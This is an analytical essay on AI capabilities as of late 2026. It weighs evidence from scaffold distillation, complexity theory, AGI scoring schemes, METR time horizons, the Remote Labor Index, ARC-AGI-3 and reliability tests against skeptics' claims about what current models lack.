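In *Training with Harnesses*, Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026) applied self-distillation to a scaffold that retrieves similar solved examples, drafts an answer, retrieves examples for and against it, and answers again. An 8-billion-parameter model classified 30% of chemical reactions correctly by itself and 79% with the scaffold. After distillation, it classified 91% correctly without the scaffold, and putting the scaffold back lowered this to 84%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same training data, with no scaffold, reached 90%, so practice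 on labeled examples may explain most of the gain. The scaffold's contribution was clearer in predicting criminal charges, where the model scored 70 after distillation and 62 after reinforcement learning.

Ye and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, supervise a 9-billion-parameter model. Using guidance taken from the optimized scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol checked each step the smaller model proposed and corrected any that needed it before they ran. The researchers then fine-tuned the smaller model on the corrected runs. In the minimal scaffold, its average score rose from 23.3% to 44.3%, slightly above the 41.7% it had reached with the optimized scaffolds before fine-tuning. It learned habits such as reopening a spreadsheet after saving it. It also used fewer tokens, partly because it no longer had to read the optimized scaffold's long instructions. In chemistry, though, the fine-tuned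 model scored 30%, compared with 38% for the original model with the optimized scaffold. That scaffold also supplied knowledge of reactions and software for checking molecules.

The results depended heavily on the form of training. In chemistry, the model scored 12% both before and after fine-tuning on its own runs inside the optimized scaffold. Fine-tuning it on GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in that scaffold lowered the score to 3%, apparently because the model kept trying to call tools that were no longer available.

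A model that has absorbed one scaffold can still benefit from another. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) trained an image generator on prompts that its scaffold had improved. After training, the system did slightly better without the scaffold's written skills than it had with them before. A new set of skills then raised its average score again.

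### A student of the same size

The strongest contrary evidence is in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, by Gai, Block and Risteski. They put a model inside a scaffold that searches for answers, and recorded every step, including wrong turns. They then trained a student model of the same size to write out the whole search, and tested it without outside help.

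They used tiny models, with about 680,000 weights, for their simplest tasks. In one, the model had to write 64 nested brackets of four kinds and close each with the matching bracket. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a grid of 25 squares.

One scaffold used backtracking. After each proposed step, a verifier estimated the chance that the model would finish correctly. If V was the chance before the step and V′ the chance after it, the scaffold undid the step with probability 1 − V′/V or a small minimum probability, whichever was larger. A step that lowered the chance from 0.8 to 0.2 therefore had a 75% chance of being undone. For Sokoban, Gai and colleagues also used A* search, which always continues from whichever position found so far has the lowest sum of moves made and distance from the box to the target. At each position, the search tried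 only the model's two most probable moves.

With A* search, the model solved 99% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles and 98% of those in a set that favored longer solutions. Student models that started as copies of the original and trained on its searches did about as well as the original did without a scaffold. Student models trained from scratch did worse. Training on twenty times as many searches made almost no difference.

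The same gap appeared in competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The scaffold had the model write several solutions and combine them in groups until one was left. It used 85 calls to the model and solved 43.6% of the problems, compared with about 31% for a single call. Students trained to write out the whole process in one pass leveled off near 36%, and their scores collapsed when the training records came from the deepest trees of combined solutions. Fine-tuning all of the student's weights instead of a small added set made little difference. Gai and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter student, which did better than the smaller model with its scaffold.

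A larger model probably also knows more mathematics, so that last result doesn't isolate the ability to absorb a search. The tiny models are better evidence because they all learned from the same data. With backtracking, the largest students overtook the scaffold on both bracket and Sokoban problems. With A* search, the gap shrank from 65 points to 13 as the students grew, but none caught up with the scaffold.

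Simpler scaffolds were easier to absorb. When the scaffold only deleted the last four brackets after each mistake, a student of the same size got 97% of ordinary strings right, compared with 99.6% for the scaffold with a perfect verifier. On strings with an unfamiliar mix of brackets, the student got 68% right and the scaffold 87%. This helps reconcile these results with Zhao's and Ye's successes, because Zhao's scaffolds used a short, fixed series of calls, and Ye's student could still act, read the result and act again. The training method may also matter, since Gai and colleagues had their students imitate complete records, which had also failed for Ye and colleagues in chemistry.

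### Finding a path through a graph

Gai and colleagues also prove, under one unproven assumption, that some scaffolds do work that a certain class of students cannot learn. For example, a graph might have six points, with one-way links from 1 to 2, 1 to 4, 2 to 3, 4 to 5, and 3 to 6. The task is to decide whether a path leads from 1 to 6. The model can answer only whether a link runs from one given point to another.

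The scaffold keeps a list of visited points, starting with 1. It first queries the model about links from 1 to the other five points, and adds 2 and 4 to the list. It then queries the model about links from those two to the three unvisited points, and adds 3 and 5. Two more queries show that 3 links to 6, so there is a path from 1 to 6, found with 13 queries in total. For a graph of N points, this method never needs more than N² queries, and its lists take up only a few bits per point.

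The student gets the whole graph and has to find the answer itself. This is the general form of the earlier flight problem. A network of fixed depth can compute only what TC0 circuits can, and the proof uses a class called NL to show that the problem is probably too hard for these circuits. NL contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer could solve with very little memory if it always guessed the right next step. For the graph, such a computer would guess one point after another and store only its current point and the number of steps taken.

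Path-finding is as hard as any problem in NL, because every problem in the class can be turned into a graph whose points are the possible states of a computer solving it and whose links are the computer's legal steps. A TC0 circuit can do this conversion, so if TC0 circuits could also find paths in graphs of every size, they could solve every problem in NL. Most computer scientists believe TC0 circuits can't do this. If they're right, no student model of fixed depth can match the scaffold on all graphs.

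A chain of thought doesn't help if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of 1,000 symbols, a chain of 10 binary symbols has 1,024 possible versions, and a circuit can check them all in parallel by adding only two layers. A chain of 1,000 binary symbols has about 10^301 versions, too many for this argument to work.

### Where the proof stops

As in the flight problem, a long enough chain of thought removes the obstacle. In one experiment, a small model had to evaluate arithmetic expressions with 20 operations. When it learned to write 19 of the 20 steps instead of 18, its accuracy without the scaffold jumped to match the scaffold's. More depth also removes the obstacle, provided the number of layers grows with the graph, so a large enough student can do the task for graphs up to any given size.

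Like the earlier theorems about transformers, this one can't explain a particular failure, such as a student's on a 25-square Sokoban grid. But it makes limited capacity a more plausible explanation, which the experiments with larger students independently support.

It also depends on the belief that TC0 does not contain NL, and other widely held beliefs about computational complexity have been overturned in 2026. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Aaronson recalls colleagues' extreme confidence that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, was 2. OpenAI has proved that it is 9/4. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced in October that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another common assumption about which problems are hard, is false.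 Neither result directly concerns NL and TC0, but both are reasons to put less weight on what most experts believe.

Long chains also have a practical limit. Gai and colleagues found no clear benefit from scaffolds that made seven or fewer calls to a 4-billion-parameter model built for proofs. A 40-call scaffold did help, but a full record of its work took about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times the model's context window.

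### Revealed or added?

In the graph example, the model can identify every link, but the scaffold chooses the questions and stores the answers, so the scaffold isn't revealing a hidden ability to find paths. If the assumption about NL holds, a student with fixed depth and a short chain of thought could not do that work on every graph, however it was trained. Scaffolds therefore don't always just bring out what a model can already do.

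Aschenbrenner could reply that current models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A reasoning model can keep its own list of visited points, and if it does so without instructions, it has absorbed the search just as earlier models absorbed step-by-step reasoning. But it would still have to carry out the steps. In the arithmetic experiment, the model matched its scaffold only when it wrote out nearly all the steps.

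## Which of the missing components had been supplied by late 2026?

The answer depends on what "supply" means. In the test sense, a system supplies a missing ability if it passes the relevant tests. In the general sense, it must succeed across domains without a redesign. In the process sense, it must also work by the same kind of process as that ability.

Most of the evidence concerns text and software. For the physical world, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a set of simulated robot tasks that the company ran itself, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1.

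The table rates six gaps from the skeptics' lists as of December 2026. "Unmet" means that nobody has shown the component working in that sense, not that nobody can.

| Missing component | Test sense | General sense | Process sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate reasoning | Met: solves problems that the same networks miss when they answer at once | Partly met: strongest where a program can check the answer | Partly met: each step builds on the last, but self-checking is unreliable |
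| Planning | Met: long proofs and disguised planning problems | Partly met: works best where an agent can test and undo its steps | Partly met: recall of familiar plans no longer explains the scores |
| Lasting memory | Partly met: saved notes carry facts between sessions | Partly met: notes suit any subject, but models often fail to use them | Unmet: the weights of a deployed model normally stay fixed |
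| Learning on the job | Partly met: about a quarter of the possible gain at best on Continual Learning Bench | Unmet: gains vary by task and are sometimes negative | Unmet: products learn from all users together, not from one workplace |
| Learning from little experience | Partly met: translation into Kalamang from a dictionary and a grammar | Unmet: almost no improvement over 30 playthroughs of a card game | Unmet: reinforcement learning still needs a great many attempts |
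| Understanding the physical world | Partly met: simulated robot tasks | Unmet: a simulator is weak evidence about homes and workshops | Unmet by LeCun's standard, a model that predicts the results of actions |

Planning in the process sense is the least clear case. Kambhampati's best evidence that models were recalling plans was that they failed when he renamed the objects in a problem. Newer models don't fail when the objects are renamed. His other complaint, that training turns planning into memory, is harder to test, and people also come to remember plans they have practiced.

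Lasting memory rates higher than learning on the job because it requires less. A system can remember the shopkeeper's rule by keeping a note that reads "crates: deposit account", but a bookkeeper who had learned from the rule would also know what to do about the gas cylinders.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a single score for a whole system. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated person. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% would be AGI.

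| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

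Each ability has narrower parts. Reasoning has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning, and 1 for adapting to unstated rules. Planning, which LeCun and Kambhampati consider a central gap in language models, is worth 1 point out of 100, and GPT-5 earned that point.

Storage means taking in new information and keeping it. The sample questions test whether an assistant can recall the name of a person it met yesterday or the ending of a draft novel it read the day before, or produce a balance sheet that follows a standard discussed earlier in the week. Both models scored zero on every part of this ability because their fixed weights keep nothing from earlier sessions. An assistant that saved its conversations to files could answer many such questions, so a current product's score would depend heavily on whether files count as memory.

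Two other papers from 2025 accept the scores but dispute how to combine them. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing new between sessions can be generally intelligent, however high its other scores are. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root, so one weak score lowers the result more than it would lower an ordinary average. GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 on the four parts of working memory, for an ordinary average of 43.8 and a geometric mean of 1.9 by the paper's calculation.

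A strict geometric mean of those scores would be zero, because one of them is zero. The figure of 1.9 is consistent with replacing that zero with 0.0001. Replacing it with 1 would give 19, so the method clearly shows a gap but is a poor guide to how much it matters.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's time horizon also measures a whole system, since each model works inside a scaffold. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

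p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If h were 27 hours and β were 1, the model would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours and 10% of those that take 243 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, using new and harder tasks with checkable answers. METR had considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its previous tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and growth to 27 hours by November 2026 implies a doubling every 4.2 months. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, so growth may have sped up, though the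 change of tasks makes the two rates hard to compare.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of how long they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and the 27-hour figure could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

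The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. The people METR timed knew as little about each project as a new freelancer would, so someone who knew the project might need much less than 27 hours. Models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

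At its 50% horizon, a model may still succeed reliably on some tasks and fail reliably on others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and it always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The value of a 50% success rate depends on whether someone checks the work. A commenter on Marcus's post *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that it can transform the work of a researcher who reviews every result, but would be a disaster if the output went straight to customers.

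METR has also started to test judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, too. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks, so the weakness may not last.

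### Complete paid jobs

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an agent can do work that a client would accept. Its 240 projects come from the freelance market and cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that they represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good.

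The best agent scored 2.5% on the index when it came out. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's November table lists 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

Some of the earlier increase probably came from better scaffolds. The Center for AI Safety ran the newer models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, added a tool for operating graphical programs, and allowed up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that reviews each draft as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. The center found this review loop especially useful but did not report its effect separately. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the rise from 4.2% for Opus 4.6 to 8.3% for Opus 4.8 came from the model and how much from the scaffold.

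These projects have no equivalent of Lean. The center built an AI judge and tuned it on older models, but the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. To notice this, a judge has to inspect the 3D model in professional software, which current agents do badly.

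METR's method doesn't work on the index either. It assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, but agents' success on these projects did not fall as human time rose. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. The 27-hour horizon is therefore little help in predicting whether an agent can do a particular 27-hour commission.

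Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to accompany real usefulness, but note that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Employees often have to find out what the project is, so a high score on the index would still leave out much of what they do.

Epoch AI came closer to this by testing models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch graded them by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including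 the two newer ones in its title, and none met the standard for an employee. Eleven tasks at one research organization are a small sample, but they include the kind of background knowledge that the freelance projects mostly leave out.

### What the skeptics say now

LeCun lists fewer missing components than he did in 2024. He now grants that models excel at mathematics and programming, and his objections are mainly about the physical world. Fable 5.2's score on simulated robot tasks is directly relevant to those objections, but a simulator leaves out much of the unpredictability that he thinks language models can't handle.

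Bengio and Marcus both co-authored the 2025 paper *A Definition of AGI*. In 2019, Bengio had said that deep learning captured only fast, automatic thinking. The paper gives GPT-5 seven points out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning, which it defines as the deliberate control of attention to solve problems that learned habits can't handle. Marcus had mainly asked for explicit symbols. By co-authoring the paper, he endorsed a broader list of requirements, where the largest gap is memory, though this doesn't mean he has stopped asking for symbols.

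Chollet has less reason to revise his list, because he judges a system by how efficiently it learns and never took high scores as proof of intelligence. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without written reasoning would be strong evidence against him if the model had seen few similar puzzles in training, but we don't know how many it saw.

Patel has changed his forecast much more than his diagnosis. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had seen how fast AI advanced in mathematics, and he thinks AI research has even more to gain than mathematics from solving well-defined problems. He also cites a METR assessment that Anthropic was making progress on such problems twice as fast as a year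 before, mostly because of its own use of AI.

Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still described AIs as worse than people at almost everything, and said that their lack of some learning abilities limits their productivity. He said of GPT-6, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." He still thinks much the same things are missing as in June 2025, but he now expects automated researchers to supply them by making as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

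Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, argues that researchers must first define a measure of progress that a model can't game, and that this is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. That gain was from one model to the next, whereas Patel's measure is about how fast a model improves with practice. The models that played Earthborne Rangers barely improved over repeated games.

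A narrower definition of AGI makes the remaining gap look smaller. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, and defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. This definition leaves out most jobs, where such tasks are only part of the work.

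## Do added components leave a core deficit in place?

Suppose the shopkeeper hires an engineer, who writes a note about crate deposits and a check that enforces it. A month later the first gas cylinders arrive, and the engineer has to write another note and check. The accounts keep improving, but the model is no better at working out what an unfamiliar invoice requires. Skeptics suspect that scaffolds, tools and post-training mostly work this way. On their view, each addition handles the cases somebody foresaw, but the underlying weakness shows up again in the next new situation.

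Higher scores can't settle the matter, because this argument also predicts them. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes how much specialized work goes into raising scores. AI companies pay people to turn old documents into polished Word files, draft realistic securities filings and write model market research. Patel estimates that each such skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and grading rules. We would doubt the abilities of a person who needed hundreds of teachers to learn to format a document, even if the finished document looked perfect.

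"Core deficit" can mean several things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Sutskever and Chollet worry mainly that models generalize poorly to unfamiliar situations. Another possible deficit is unreliability at basic tasks, even in a model that does well on hard ones. A third is needing far more data than a person to learn the same thing.

### Games without instructions

The most direct test of generalization is a set of 135 small computer games that Chollet helped design, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable objects, so a player can rely only on very general knowledge, such as that objects persist and things fall. The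 foundation published 25 games and kept the other 110 private. It made the private ones harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a* actions, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a small bonus for beating the baseline. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more because early ones serve as a tutorial.

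Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. So its statement that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all. The baseline is also fairly demanding, because it is roughly the median number of actions among only those who finished the level.

When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays from two slightly later models, which also scored under 0.5%. In one common failure, a model correctly identified what an action did but misinterpreted the game as a whole.

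Researchers at Duke University built a scaffold that let a model run code to search its record of past moves, and they designed it around three public games. In two games outside that set, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with the scaffold in a version of one and stayed at 0% in the other. The foundation concluded that such scaffolds don't carry over to games their designers haven't seen, which seemed to confirm the skeptics' argument. The example only partly supports that conclusion, because the scaffold did help in one of the two games.

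Six months later, results for GPT-6 Astra changed this assessment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two scaffolds, neither designed for these games. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories.

| System | Scaffold | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
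| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Standard | Private | 0.5% |
| OPINE-World, July 2026 | Custom | Public | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Not specified | Private | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard | Private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Preserves reasoning | Private | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | Not specified | Private | 100% |

The July scores for Opus 5 and the November score come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. OPINE-World, one of the best custom systems, uses one agent to play and another to write and test a program that imitates the game. Its score is self-reported on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* and isn't directly comparable with the others, because it comes from the public games, which are easier.

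With the scaffold that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had predicted that people would keep an advantage on this measure even after AI could finish the games, and it acknowledges that they didn't. People were still much cheaper. They received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed, while Astra's best run cost about $340 per game.

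The Decoder reported that when the games came out, Chollet thought that either a true artificial general intelligence would eventually solve them, or AI was only an automation tool that would need human help with every new task. Astra's result counts heavily against the second position, because nobody wrote instructions for the private games. It doesn't show that Astra is a general intelligence, since a narrower system might solve them too. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is one, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

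A skeptic can still suspect that a model scores well because it has practiced on similar tasks. On the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a Gemini 3 model's reasoning used the correct number code for the colors, although its prompt didn't mention the code, so the model had evidently seen a lot of similar material. A developer could also train a model on thousands of games that imitate the ones in the test, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has done this.

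Weaker models can do well on one format and badly on the next. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The best models have now done well on both, which is evidence of generalization, but the next unfamiliar format will be a better test of it than another perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A model that beats people at unfamiliar games may still miscount the mugs in a picture. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The models had to answer without tools.

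The questions come in 136 families, each with four questions that test the same skill with different details. Each model answered every question six times. To measure reliability, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that 16 answers, four to each question in a family, would all be right. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91% to 63%.

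Some drop is inevitable when all 16 answers must be right. GPT-6.2 Astra's answers were right 97.8% of the time on average. If every answer independently had that chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 70% of the time (0.978^16). The actual figure was 92%, because Astra's errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

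If a model lacked a basic skill such as counting, it should fail whole families of questions, but this mostly didn't happen. Gemini 4 Carbon reliably solved 80.5% of the families, close to the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four versions in each family were independent. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but almost always solved the other three. The models seem to have the skills but fail to apply them when certain details change, which is closer to weak generalization than to a missing component.

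Kelly and colleagues had another model sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its reliability rose by 42 points in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but by only 3 points in vision. This fits the skeptics' argument well, because the added reasoning fixed one kind of error but left another almost unchanged. In 8% of wrong answers, the models answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the usual solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. These answers are good examples of the recall that skeptics accuse models of, but they are a small share of the errors.

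These rates don't describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Individual testers correctly answered 91% of the original questions, one per family, but all four testers were right on only 86 of the 136. Nobody tested the same person repeatedly on all the versions, so we don't know how people would do on the stricter measure. In a larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on logic and arithmetic, almost the reverse of the models, whose mistakes look more foolish to us.

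The weakness is also shrinking quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 reliably solved 50% of the families, and Fable 5.2, released about ten weeks later, solved 74%. If that continues, unreliability on easy questions will look more like slow progress in vision than a core deficit.

### Do scaffolds change how agents use evidence?

The skeptics' argument implies that changing the scaffold should leave a model's way of thinking largely unchanged. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with two scaffolds in eight kinds of scientific work, over more than 25,000 runs. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. In others, the agent had to choose experiments and interpret the results to find something hidden, such as which metals were dissolved in a sample.

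One study used separate quizzes to estimate each language model's knowledge and reasoning ability in every field, then fitted a statistical model to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that the statistical model explained, and the scaffold accounted for 1.5%.

Ríos-García and colleagues also had a language model label the steps in a sample of runs, for example as forming a hypothesis, testing it or changing a belief. In 68% of these runs, the agent gathered some evidence and carried on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. The agent revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of the runs. They concluded that better scaffolds alone can't fix these failures.

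Their comparison of scaffolds doesn't fully support that conclusion. The two scaffolds differed mainly in how the model wrote its requests for tools. Neither required an agent to list rival hypotheses, say what result would refute each one, or explain how a new measurement changed its view. They also labeled runs from only one scaffold, ReAct, because those runs contained explicit reasoning. So the study shows that choosing one scaffold over the other made little difference to success, but it doesn't compare how agents used evidence in each.

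Another experiment further supports their conclusion. Before a new attempt, they gave agents part of the record of an earlier successful run. On tasks with a known procedure, one or two steps raised success above its usual level. On the hidden-structure tasks, success rose only when the record contained nearly the whole solution, so a good start was evidently not enough. However, an example of good work helps in a different way from a scaffold that blocks an answer until the agent has tested it.

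The study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind current models. It also labeled only AI agents' records, so it doesn't show how often human scientists ignore their results. The agents may also have adapted their habits to the task more than Ríos-García and colleagues allow. They left evidence unused in 82% of runs with a known procedure, where a routine result may need no response, and in 60% of runs where the evidence mattered most. Sixty percent is still a poor record, and repeating the study with GPT-6.2 and a scaffold that enforces testing would show whether a core deficit remains.

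### A million times more data?

The claim about data is the easiest to quantify. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to some 200 million tokens by adulthood. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls this "close to a million fold difference". That ratio is near the top of the range his figures imply. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's 200 million, and the ratio reaches a million only at 200 trillion.

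The choice of unit matters even more. Patel estimates that including everything a person sees, hears and feels raises the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens would then have had perhaps a thousand times as much data as a person. LeCun's count in bytes gives a four-year-old more data than a language model.

Patel doubts that the extra sensory data explains much, because people who are blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. A deaf person who uses sign language and reads may take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This is a good reason to think no single sense is essential, though a blind child still hears, touches things and learns from what happens. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes the same point about disability and also suggests that children may learn efficiently because they choose what to explore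 and ask about. If so, some of the gap would come from how developers select training data.

Evolution might also have given people a head start. Patel replies that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model are terabytes, so evolution can't have stored the equivalent of a trained network there. Evolution could still have found a much better way of learning, which would support the claim that current models lack one.

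Perhaps the gap would close if models were as large as brains. Patel tests this with a formula from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla. It predicts a model's average error on text from its number of weights, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E, A and B are constants. When developers divide a fixed amount of computation optimally between model size N and data D, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term (0.28/0.34). An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large without raising the error. It would therefore need about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)). Patel rounds this to ten, which is far less than a thousand or a million. The formula describes text-prediction errors in models far smaller than a brain, so we can't use it to predict exactly what a brain-sized network would do.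 It does suggest that size alone won't close the gap.

Patel's best evidence compares how people and models learn a new skill, rather than how much they learn over a whole lifetime. A person who already knows how to program doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but a trained model needs a great many examples to add a skill. He also argues that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that self-driving systems need at least 1,000 times more data even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier physical experience are counted.

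### Paying once for inefficient learning

The usual reply is that this inefficiency may not matter, because developers need to train a model only once. No one would train a programmer who had to read all the public code on GitHub first, but a model can process that code in months and then be used by everybody. Patel accepts this argument for common office tasks, which developers can train models on in advance.

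Learning within a session is also far more efficient than learning in the weights. Astra and the human testers were both new to each ARC-AGI-3 game, and Astra needed about half as many actions. Astra had far more prior training, but experienced workers also draw on prior training when they pick up a new job faster than beginners. Anyone who says that models learn inefficiently now has to specify whether they mean learning within a session or in the weights.

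Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that updating a model's weights is too inefficient a way to learn from the little data that work such as running a company provides, while learning within a session is limited by the memory it requires. Patel therefore sees sample efficiency and learning on the job as closely connected problems.

Evidence from longer tasks has so far favored the skeptics, since models barely improved over repeated plays of the card game Earthborne Rangers. But two of the three models tested, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and newer models might do better at the game. If they improved as quickly as a human beginner, inefficient pretraining would matter much less to anyone using them.

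### Strengths that cover for weaknesses

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a strength makes up for a serious weakness and hides it. Their main example is a huge context window used in place of long-term memory. They say this takes a lot of computation and won't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. They also say search tools can hide a model's failure to recall reliably what it learned in training.

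A deaf person can compensate by reading lips and really follow a conversation. But lipreading fails when the speaker turns away, so it matters to know that the person isn't hearing the words. A long context similarly gives a model a real ability with its own limits. It fails when the history outgrows the window, or when the model doesn't notice which old message is relevant to a new invoice.

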